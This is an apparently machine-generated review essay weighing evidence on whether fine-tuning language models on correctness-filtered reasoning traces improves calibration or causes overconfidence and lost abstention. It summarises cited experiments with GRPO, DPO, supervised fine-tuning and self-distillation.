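# Calibration of language models fine-tuned on filtered reasoning traces

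## The case that training on correct traces improves calibration

Many language models learn to reason by imitating reasoning traces, the step-by-step solutions that a model writes before its final answer. Developers often filter these traces and keep only those whose final answer is correct. Such training can change a model's calibration, which is the match between its confidence and its accuracy: a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Published results conflict on whether calibration gets better or worse.

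The argument that training on correct traces improves calibration starts from the loss function. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a set of example texts. It minimises cross-entropy, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, base their case on the standard result that cross-entropy equals, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model. This divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and it is lowest when the two match. Pretraining, a model's initial training on large amounts of text, uses the same loss, as do rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a developer samples many solutions from a model and trains it on the correct ones, and trace distillation,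 in which a stronger teacher model writes the solutions. If the argument carries over, all three should bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

### Why the loss should matter

Suppose a model must answer yes or no to a set of questions it cannot tell apart, "yes" is right for a fraction q of them, and the model puts probability p on "yes". Its expected cross-entropy is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. If "yes" is right 70% of the time, the model minimises its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 70%. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is linear in p, so if q is even slightly above one half, the reward is highest at p = 1, where the model is certain of "yes".

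Xie and colleagues make this argument about the methods developers use. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples several answers to a question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Over many updates, a small advantage compounds until the favoured output is close to certain. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and increases the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the starting model. Its objective doesn't tie the absolute probability of either answer to a frequency in the data.

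The claim that reinforcement learning harms calibration is old and fairly widely accepted. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that a chat model tuned on human feedback looked very miscalibrated, and that a single temperature setting of 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities, largely corrected this. The paper added that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that temperature adjustment could not fix. By May 2026, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) treated it as known that training on binary correctness rewards worsens calibration. The harder question is whether the calibration benefit of cross-entropy training carries over from ordinary text to filtered reasoning traces.

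Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a more careful version of the likelihood argument that is less encouraging about traces. They group a model's sampled outputs by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They prove that this confidence is calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a certain simple family would lower the model's test loss. For example, if a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on 60% of them, shifting some probability away from its most likely answer whenever its confidence is 70% would lower the loss. They assume that pretraining will already have made such easy improvements, and offer partial support for this assumption.

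To make the adjustment, the model must be able to predict how its own answers will be distributed before it starts to write. This is plausible for a one-word answer but often not for a long derivation, because the answer depends on working the model has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models, which have had only pretraining, would be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence and could lose that calibration when they reason step by step. They found this pattern across four datasets and models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The rigorous version of the likelihood argument thus gives the least reason to expect calibration in the kind of output that trace training produces.

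Xie and colleagues themselves state that the training data must represent the task on which the model will be used. Correct-only data fit this condition poorly. If a model gets a question right in six samples out of ten, the filter discards the four failures, and the right answer then has a frequency of 100% in the data. Human labels are also nearly always right, yet classifiers trained on them can still be calibrated, because the loss lowers their confidence on labels they cannot predict. Filtered traces differ from human labels in two respects. A question that the model never solves contributes no trace, so easy questions are overrepresented. The final answer also always follows a trace that leads to it, and is always correct. Such data therefore do not train the model to be less confident once it has written a trace, even though some of its traces will be wrong in use.

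### One model, three losses

In the main experiment behind this view, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, in three ways on the same material: supervised training with cross-entropy, GRPO with a binary reward for correctness, and DPO with the supervised targets as preferred answers. Each run lasted 1,600 steps. They drew 5,000 samples per task, 35,000 in all, from the training splits of their benchmarks. Four of the tasks have labels as answers: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), AG News (news topics), CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag (both multiple choice). For these they used the original labels without traces. For GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths word problems, they sampled traces from the model itself and kept the first that reached the correct answer. For TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that they tested with and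 without retrieved documents, they sampled until an answer matched the reference.

When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own traces, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6%. When they instead used the solutions that come with GSM8K, accuracy fell to 83.1%.

They measured confidence in two ways. On the label tasks, it is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. On GSM8K and TriviaQA, the model answers and then receives the prompt "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." Confidence is then the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.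 The TriviaQA columns are for questions without documents.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mean ECE, seven tasks | Mean AUROC | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.069 | 0.773 | 0.255 | 0.829 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.030 | 0.897 | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.052 | 0.799 | 0.191 | 0.869 |
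| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.047 | 0.629 | 0.172 | 0.851 |

The supervised model has the best result in every column, and better accuracy cannot explain this. On TriviaQA, its accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%, while its calibration error fell by four fifths. Xie and colleagues also showed a practical use for the better calibration by letting the model look up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Changing the threshold made little difference with the starting model, because most of its confidences were near 0 or 1. With the supervised model, a threshold of 0.7 triggered retrieval on 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from retrieving on every question.

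In Xie and colleagues' experiment, GRPO and DPO both ended with a lower average ECE than the starting model, and only DPO lost discrimination. These results are milder than the claim in their abstract that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy without changing how the model expresses doubt. By their account, Qwen3 had already gone through GRPO before release, so the experiment is closer to a test of whether each method can repair calibration than of what it does to a fresh base model. The DPO run was also unusual on the open-ended tasks, GSM8K and TriviaQA, because the rejected answer was an empty string, from which a model can learn little about wrong answers.

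The breakdown by confidence level fits the likelihood argument well. Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the supervised model's fifth group, accuracy was 44% and mean confidence was 46%; in the sixth, both were 64%. In the GRPO model's fifth group, accuracy was also 44%, but mean confidence was about 1%; in the sixth, accuracy was 67% and mean confidence was 96%. The GRPO model's confidence jumps from near 0 to near 100% as accuracy crosses one half, which is what the straight-line reward in the calculation above predicts.

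### Lessons in judging answers

The main objection to treating this as a result about correct traces comes from an appendix to the same paper. The training mix included self-evaluation examples for GSM8K and TriviaQA, which Xie and colleagues built from both correct and incorrect traces. Each example contained an answer, a question about whether it was correct, and the true verdict. On the open-ended tasks, the confidence score measures this same judgement.

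The yes/no calculation applies to these examples directly. If, among answers that look alike to the model, 60% are correct, cross-entropy pulls the probability of "Yes" to 60%. The incorrect traces do essential work here. Without them every verdict in the data would be "Yes", and the loss would be lowest for a model that said "Yes" with certainty to everything. At the supervised model's accuracy on TriviaQA, that policy would give an ECE of about 0.47, far worse than the 0.255 it started from. (This is arithmetic on a hypothetical model. A real run on correct traces alone, with no self-evaluation examples, might leave the Yes/No judgement roughly where it was.)

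Xie and colleagues report no such run, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from imitating correct solutions and how much from practice at assessing solutions. The label tasks don't settle this either, because their training data contained no traces. The experiment does support the narrower claim that the loss matters. Cross-entropy training on a mixture of successes and failures produced graded confidence, whereas GRPO, given the same self-evaluation material and a binary reward for each right verdict, still produced confidences near 0 and 1.

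Later work also deliberately uses the failures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The confidence targets in this stage combine the model's success rate on a question with the correctness of the individual response. The paper reports lower calibration error across 16 benchmarks.

### Supervised answers without traces

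*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is often cited on the same side of the argument. It compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For commonsense multiple choice, training used 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, with a further test on OpenBookQA. For content moderation, training used 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation set, with a further test on XSTest, where the model labels prompts safe or unsafe. Confidence was the probability of the decision token, the single letter or word that gives the verdict.

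Supervised fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than GRPO in all twelve pairings of model and dataset. On CommonsenseQA, the 1.7-billion model's ECE fell from 29.9 percentage points to 7.4 after supervised fine-tuning and to 24.4 after GRPO. The 8-billion model's fell from 16.8 to 6.0 and 14.8 respectively. Supervised fine-tuning kept its advantage on datasets that neither method had trained on, though the gap shrank to almost nothing for the largest model on OpenBookQA (4.3 against 4.9). GRPO was usually more accurate, by about three points on average. As in Xie and colleagues' experiment, GRPO always reduced calibration error relative to the starting model, and the authors again attribute this to the rise in accuracy, since nearly all confidences stayed close to 1.

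The comparison has limited bearing on trace training, though, because none of its models learned by imitating traces. The supervised models were trained only on the decision token, using datasets that contained no reasoning, and they answered directly. The GRPO models wrote a trace before deciding. The two groups therefore differed in both the loss and the presence of a trace.

Further experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues suggest that the trace accounts for much of the difference. They sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from the untuned models and measured the probability of the decision token. It was above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the answers, depending on model and dataset, whether or not the decision was right. They then took cases where the model had been nearly certain of its decision and replaced its trace with one from another example that argued for a different label. The decision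 flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision also had a probability close to 1. They conclude that the decision token merely extracts the conclusion of the trace. Its probability reflects how clearly the trace points to a label, rather than how likely the label is to be correct.

If that is so, we should not expect supervised training on complete traces to reproduce the good calibration of the supervised models in this experiment. A model that imitates traces also writes its reasoning first and then reads off the answer, so little uncertainty remains by the time it reaches the decision token. Yaldiz and colleagues did not test this, but their remedy for GRPO fits the explanation. They applied a cross-entropy loss to the decision token and, when the answer was wrong, used a uniform distribution over all options as the target. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter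 model's ECE from 24.4 to 16.0 at the same accuracy. Here too, the improvement came from training on failures, which a correctness filter removes.

### Stated confidence after slow thinking

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from a different measure, the confidence that a model states in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning, instruction-tuned models from the same families. (For Qwen3, it compared the model's thinking and non-thinking modes.) Each model reasoned through a question, assessed its own answer and chose one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a ten-percentage-point range of probability. The questions came from TriviaQA, NonambigQA (also factual questions), and mathematical and non-mathematical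 subsets of two hard multiple-choice benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models were strictly better calibrated, meaning better on every calibration metric, in 33 of 36 settings, where a setting is one model on one dataset. The count should be 32, because the full results in the appendix show another loss, on ECE, for one model on the MMLU-Pro mathematics subset. The main results also give QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode identical figures to three decimals on all six datasets. This looks like a copying error, and it probably means that the evidence covers five models, not six. Neither problem changes the overall pattern of better calibration in the reasoning models.

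Much more depends on how developers trained these models, which Yoon and colleagues do not describe. R1-Distill-Qwen, a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions from its larger reasoning model R1, is the only one of the six that can safely represent training on traces alone. The title of QwQ's announcement mentions reinforcement learning. For the other four, the paper gives no basis for separating the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning. The relevant comparison for trace training is therefore between R1-Distill-Qwen and its instruction-tuned sibling, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

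| Dataset | Accuracy, sibling | Accuracy, R1-Distill | ECE, sibling | ECE, R1-Distill | AUROC, sibling | AUROC, R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.718 | 0.727 | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | 0.517 | 0.491 | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| SuperGPQA, maths | 0.485 | 0.592 | 0.230 | 0.115 | 0.621 | 0.677 |
| SuperGPQA, other | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.431 | 0.245 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
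| MMLU-Pro, maths | 0.669 | 0.785 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.806 | 0.842 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 0.560 | 0.646 | 0.230 | 0.039 | 0.636 | 0.654 |

The trace-trained model, R1-Distill, has lower calibration error than its sibling on five of six datasets, often by half or more. On the two factual datasets, accuracy either barely changed or fell, so the improvement there must come from the stated confidence. The sibling put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence ranges, while R1-Distill spread its answers more widely, although it also rarely stated confidence below 55%.

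R1-Distill kept its ECE advantage on TriviaQA (0.070 against the sibling's 0.129) when Yoon and colleagues sampled its answers at the recommended temperature instead of always taking the most probable token, but its small AUROC advantage disappeared (0.767 against 0.769). The ECE advantage mostly disappeared when the models had to write a bare probability such as 0.95 instead of choosing a phrase. R1-Distill's ECE was then 0.184 against 0.195 on TriviaQA and marginally worse on NonambigQA, at 0.380 against 0.374, but its AUROC was clearly better on both sets. R1-Distill therefore kept some advantage under each variation, but whether that was better calibration or better discrimination depended on the answer format.

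Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call slow thinking, the habit of exploring alternatives, checking and backtracking. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 cut R1-Distill's traces down to the steps that supported the final answer, then asked R1-Distill for an answer and a confidence based on the shortened trace. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 73%, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly above the 0.150 the model got with no trace at all. On NonambigQA, ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.341. Removing only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" had a smaller, mixed effect. ECE on TriviaQA rose to 0.109, but AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837, because the model now reported almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%, and these separated right answers from wrong ones well. Deleting the passage in which the model reflected on its confidence changed little.

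The effect does not require training. Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill's traces into the prompts of ordinary instruction-tuned models, which then reasoned the same way. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4 and from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and AUROC rose for both. Yoon and colleagues take this to show that slow thinking is the source of the gains. That interpretation fits their other results, but it limits what can be claimed for training on correct traces. It implies that a student model becomes better calibrated because it learns to write traces that explore alternatives and reconsider earlier steps, and a filter that checks only the final answer also keeps correct traces that do neither.

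## The case that selecting correct traces causes overconfidence

Keeping only traces with correct final answers can raise the confidence expressed in a training set, even if the unfiltered traces were perfectly calibrated. If wrong traces tend to express less confidence, discarding them also removes most of the doubt. A student model that imitates the remaining traces will express more confidence than the model that wrote them, and it will be overconfident unless its accuracy rises to match. Supporters of this view add that cross-entropy training pushes the probability of a frequently repeated solution towards 1, and that a teacher model that has seen the answer trains the student to express certainty it has no grounds for.

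### How the filter raises confidence

Let c be the confidence that a trace carries, let R be 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p(x) be the model's success rate on question x. The mean confidence of the correct traces is E[cR | x] / p(x). By the definition of covariance, E[cR | x] = E[c | x] p(x) + Cov(c, R | x), so

E[c | x, R = 1] = E[c | x] + Cov(c, R | x) / p(x).

The last term is the inflation. It is zero when confidence does not vary with correctness among answers to the same question, and negative when the wrong traces are more confident. For a given covariance, it is largest on hard questions, where p(x) is small. It also equals (1 − p(x)) times the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong traces. On a question that the model nearly always solves, the filter removes too few traces to change the average much.

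For example, suppose 20% of the traces for a question have a stated confidence of 0.7 and are right 70% of the time, while the other 80% have a stated confidence of 0.2 and are right 20% of the time. Both groups are calibrated, and mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.30. Of every 100 traces, 30 pass the filter: 14 from the 0.7 group and 16 from the 0.2 group. Their mean confidence is (14 × 0.7 + 16 × 0.2) / 30, or 0.43. If the student learns this average while its accuracy on new questions stays at 0.30, it is overconfident by 13 percentage points.

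Overconfidence appears only if the student picks up the confident manner more readily than the better reasoning that went with it. The kept traces are all correct, so a student that reproduced them perfectly on the training questions would be right every time with a mean confidence of 0.43, which is severe underconfidence. If the student instead learned to write the two kinds of trace in the new proportions, 14 to 16, and each kind kept its old success rate, its accuracy would also rise to 0.43 and it would stay calibrated. It is plausible that the student learns the manner more readily, since a phrase like "I'm certain" is easier to copy than a sound derivation, but this is an empirical claim that does not follow from the formula.

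When confidence is calibrated within a question, as in the example, its covariance with correctness equals its variance. The formula therefore implies that the better a model's confidence distinguishes correct attempts from incorrect ones, the more the filter inflates average confidence.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

The size of the inflation in practice depends on how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question, and most measurements show weak separation. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They averaged each of four measures of token-level certainty over whole traces, then computed AUROC separately for each question from pairs of one correct and one wrong trace. The average AUROCs ranged from 0.528 to 0.615. Qwen3-8B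 reached 0.674 on the best measure, but GPT-OSS-20B never exceeded 0.529. The worked example has an AUROC of 0.69, so it assumes a closer link between confidence and correctness than these models showed.

Certainty better predicted which questions a model tends to get right, with scores from 0.659 to 0.740 on a similar scale. An ordinary AUROC combines this ability with the ability to tell right from wrong traces for the same question. On one measure, Zhou and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.799 over all pairs of right and wrong traces, but only 0.583 over pairs that answered the same question. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so a high AUROC is little help in estimating how much a filter would inflate confidence within a question.

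Confidence that a model reports about its own answer gives similar results. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 answers per question from nine instruction-tuned models on four reasoning benchmarks, then compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The right answer had the higher confidence 52.2% of the time when the model rated its answer 0 or 1, 56.1% when it gave a score from 0 to 100, and 62.3% when they used the model's probability for the 0-or-1 rating instead of the rating itself. After temperature scaling, the 0-or-1 rating had the lowest calibration error of all the methods they tried, although it was the worst at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

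Incorrect traces can also be more confident than correct ones. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) plots confidence separately for correct and incorrect traces. The two distributions are clearly separated for DS-R1-7B on GSM8K but almost overlap for Llama-3.1-8B on the science benchmark GPQA. For Qwen2.5-Math on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the incorrect traces had the higher mean confidence, so keeping only correct traces would lower the average. These plots pool all questions, so they don't isolate the within-question effect.

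The wording of answers fits the selection argument better. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The study's error rates imply that about 17% of all answers contained a hedge, so keeping only the correct answers would have cut that share by roughly a third. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also found words such as "might" and "could" more often in incorrect reasoning than in correct. Even so, hedging in *Wrong with Confidence* only weakly predicted whether an individual answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.56, and most wrong answers contained no hedge.

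### Easy questions supply more traces

Filtering also changes the mix of questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time with a confidence of 0.95, and hard questions correctly 5% of the time with a confidence of 0.05. Confidence is the same for every trace of a given question, so the inflation derived above is zero. But if a developer draws as many traces from easy questions as from hard ones, 95 of every 100 correct traces come from the easy ones. Filtering then raises mean confidence in the training set from 0.50 to about 0.91.

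Over a whole set of questions with equal sampling, the inflation is

( E[Cov(c, R | x)] + Cov(E[c | x], p(x)) ) / E[p(x)].

The first covariance is the within-question effect. The second measures how much more confident the model is on questions it tends to get right, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it will often be larger.

Filtering for correct traces can leave hard problems severely underrepresented. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the part of MetaMathQA, a widely used training set, built by rejection sampling on the MATH competition problems. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels has the most problems, but sampling produced no correct trace for 51.1% of them, and the level ended up with only 10.5% of the traces. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solved about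 40% of the problems in another mathematics set and almost always failed on about 18%. Within-question inflation is close to zero on the first group, and the second contributes almost no traces. That leaves about two fifths of the problems, those with mixed outcomes, where the filter can change confidence within a question.

Capping the number of traces per question removes this tilt, provided that every question reaches the cap. Each question then has equal weight, and the second covariance drops out. Tong and colleagues did this by sampling until each question had 40 correct traces, up to a maximum number of attempts. With more than 100 attempts per problem, their seven-billion-parameter model solved at least 90% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, so most hard questions can be included if the model makes enough attempts. But the cap does not reduce inflation within a question. It may even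 increase the total, because it gives more weight to hard questions, where that inflation tends to be largest.

It is also less clear that the question mix harms the student. Cross-entropy trains the student on what to write given the question, so a student that can recognise hard questions could still learn to state a confidence of 0.05 on them, even if it sees few. The mix matters if the student can't tell hard questions from easy ones, or if the hardest questions are missing altogether and the student carries over the tone of the easy ones. Tong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues established the imbalance, but they evaluated their models on accuracy, not calibration.

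### Repeated training on the same solution

Critics of the likelihood argument point out that each training question comes with one right answer, which a model may memorise after several passes over the data. Being certain of that answer then doesn't increase its training loss. Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the result "tuning-induced mis-calibration" in *FIRST*. Their fine-tuned models gave the most likely token more probability than its accuracy justified, and the next few tokens too little. Using several different traces per question spreads probability over more wordings, but the kept traces all end in the same answer.

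Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, tracked this over training. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems to give answers without a reasoning trace, then tested it on another 500. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to about 4,000.

| Passes over the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
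|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model became more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to find the answer in many attempts. This can happen over a set of questions if the model becomes nearly certain of its answer to each one. It cannot happen on a single question, because pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p, the probability that one attempt is right. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that is always right on one question and always wrong on another, so it scores 50% however many samples it draws. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on both questions scores 10% with one sample, but approaches 100% with many.

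Pass@k is only an indirect sign of overconfidence, so Chen and colleagues also looked at the probability the model gave its preferred answer. That probability rose with each training pass, and by the end only a small fraction of the highly confident answers were correct. They saw a similar trend on AIME 2024, a competition not in the training data.

Training on easy problems did the most harm. Early in the first epoch, further training on problems of any difficulty improved the test loss for pass@256, but near the end of the epoch, training on the easiest problems made it worse. If the same holds for filtered traces, the effects of surplus easy questions and of repetition would reinforce each other.

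The result carries over only partly to reasoning traces. When Chen and colleagues trained the same base model on the worked solutions supplied with MATH, pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.0% after three and 9.9% after five. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7%, then fell to 60.9%, a drop only slightly larger than the sampling error. The model's confidence in its most common answer rose only slightly. Neither experiment involved a correctness filter, since both used the dataset's own answers and solutions. They show that cross-entropy training can cause overconfidence without selecting samples, and that the effect was much milder when the model wrote out its working.

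Their remedy changes the loss so that an example stops contributing once its correct answer has a probability well above 1/N, where N is the number of samples the user plans to draw. On the worked solutions, an approximate version with N = 64 raised pass@64 after five passes from 60.9% to 64.3%, but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%.

### Teachers that have seen the answer

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit case that selecting for success in training causes overconfidence. It studies on-policy distillation, which is related to training on filtered traces. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher supplies token probabilities on that text as the training target. In this paper, the teacher is the same model with extra material in its prompt, such as a correct solution. Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, this method keeps wrong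 student answers in the training data. The selection comes from the teacher's prompt, which contains material that leads to success.

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions. The first is that if the extra material carries information about correctness beyond the question, no function of the question alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of success. The best estimate from the question alone, by squared error, is the student's own success rate. A student that learned this estimate would be perfectly calibrated, so this result alone is no reason to expect overconfidence. They argue that distillation prevents the student from learning that estimate by making it match the teacher case by case.

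The second proposition is that the teacher's distribution over traces has lower entropy, meaning less spread, than the distribution given the question alone. This follows from a basic fact of information theory, that informative context reduces uncertainty on average. Zhang and colleagues infer that a student trained to match the teacher must become artificially certain too. *PAST* (2026) contains a counterexample. The student writes a string of binary digits, picking each at random, and the string is correct only if all the digits are the same. The teacher is given the student's last digit in advance and writes it at every position, so it is always right and always certain. That digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the student's average target is still 50:50 and training changes nothing. *PAST* uses a different direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the methods in *The Illusion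 of Certainty*, but by symmetry a nearly certain teacher would give the same result in either direction.

The third proposition comes closest to the selection argument. If developers choose material that raises the teacher's success rate above the student's, then the teacher's success rate is on average too high a target for the student's confidence. The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Still, the proposition shows where the bias enters and why the first proposition's reassuring estimate can fail. That estimate equals the student's success rate only if the extra material is not chosen for its helpfulness.

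Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on a tool-use task, in which the model must choose software calls and fill them in. Each answer ended with a stated confidence between 0 and 1. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) puts a reference answer from the dataset into the teacher's prompt, while self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) uses a successful answer that the model has just sampled. The gap in the table is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer receives strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, it gives no credit for ties.

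| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | None | 31.0% | 0.897 | 58.7 | 0.307 |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 0.972 | 48.1 | 0.387 |
| | SDPO | 80.6% | 0.935 | 12.9 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | None | 64.7% | 0.971 | 32.4 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.996 | 32.0 | 0.085 |
| | SDPO | 66.2% | 0.973 | 31.1 | 0.504 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | None | 33.8% | 0.831 | 49.3 | 0.488 |
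| | SDFT | 45.2% | 0.882 | 43.0 | 0.397 |
| | SDPO | 63.0% | 0.949 | 31.9 | 0.505 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | None | 54.4% | 0.911 | 36.7 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.981 | 30.5 | 0.503 |
| | SDPO | 68.0% | 0.985 | 30.5 | 0.494 |

Distillation narrowed the overconfidence gap in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons with the starting model, although they write that it widened the gap in almost all settings. Mean confidence rose in all eight, as their theory predicts, but accuracy rose more. The trained models are still badly overconfident. With SDFT on the science questions, Qwen3-8B's confidence rose from 0.897 to 0.972 while its gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points.

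The stronger evidence is that SDFT cut Qwen3-8B's ranking score on tool use from 0.396 to 0.085. The model's mean confidence was 0.996, so it gave nearly every answer the same value, and its confidence no longer helped users spot mistakes. However, SDFT lowered the ranking score in only two of the four settings and raised it in the other two, and SDPO raised it in all four.

The SDFT result also has a simpler explanation than a hidden transfer of certainty. In the tool-use example that Zhang and colleagues print, the reference answer in the teacher's prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so a student trained to match that teacher could learn to write 1.0 by imitation. SDPO is closer to the situation the selection argument describes, because the model itself sampled the successful answer in the prompt. Under SDPO, mean confidence rose by between 0.2 and 11.8 points, but accuracy rose by more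 in every case.

The selection argument predicts overconfidence when confidence rises more than accuracy on new questions, and some less prominent results in the same paper test this. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with SDFT on one task and tested it on the other. In all four cases, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy was wider than the starting model's. The increase was under one point in three cases. In the fourth, Olmo-3-7B was trained on tool use and tested on science. Its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9% while its mean confidence rose from 0.831 to 0.903, widening the gap by about eight points. One clear case in four is weak evidence, but it matches the pattern in the worked example.

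As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the stated confidence, in both the student's text and the teacher's prompt, with the share of the student's own sampled answers that were correct. For Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT on the tool-use task, this raised the ranking score from 0.085 to 0.555 and brought mean confidence to within a point of accuracy.

A teacher that has seen the answer can also write traces for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve 100 mathematics problems with and without the full solution in its prompt. Including the solution cut the number of words such as "wait" and "maybe" from 182.5 to 8.8 per trace. They then trained the model separately on two sets of 800 correct traces. Training on traces written without the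 solution, which amounts to ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on traces written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes from results like these that, in general, the more the extra information presupposes the solution, the greater the risk to the student. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy and wording in this experiment, but not calibration error. Still, a student that has learned to express little doubt while its accuracy falls by more than half may well be overconfident. Both training sets had passed the same correctness check, so the check alone cannot explain the difference between them.

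## The case that the main harm is on unanswerable questions

A third view is that trace training does most of its harm on questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a number left out or a question that rests on a false premise. On this view, a student model may be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still lose the ability to abstain, which means declining to answer or pointing out that the question cannot be answered. Calibration error on TriviaQA or competition mathematics doesn't measure this loss, because every question in those sets has a known answer.

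### No example of stopping

A correctness filter compares the final answer of each trace with a reference answer. An unanswerable question has no reference, so it never enters the training set. On an answerable question, a trace that ends in "I can't tell" doesn't match the reference, and the filter discards it even if the model had good reason for doubt. The kept traces therefore contain no abstentions, and a model that never abstains has the lowest cross-entropy on them.

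The training loss doesn't determine how the student will respond to questions unlike those in training. The student could learn to finish with an answer only when the question supplies enough information, or to always finish with an answer, and both rules fit the data equally well. Supporters of this view expect it to learn the second, simpler rule, at least in part. Their argument doesn't require the kept answers to be correct, so it also applies to unfiltered traces if all the questions have answers. It also predicts fewer "I don't know" responses to hard factual questions.

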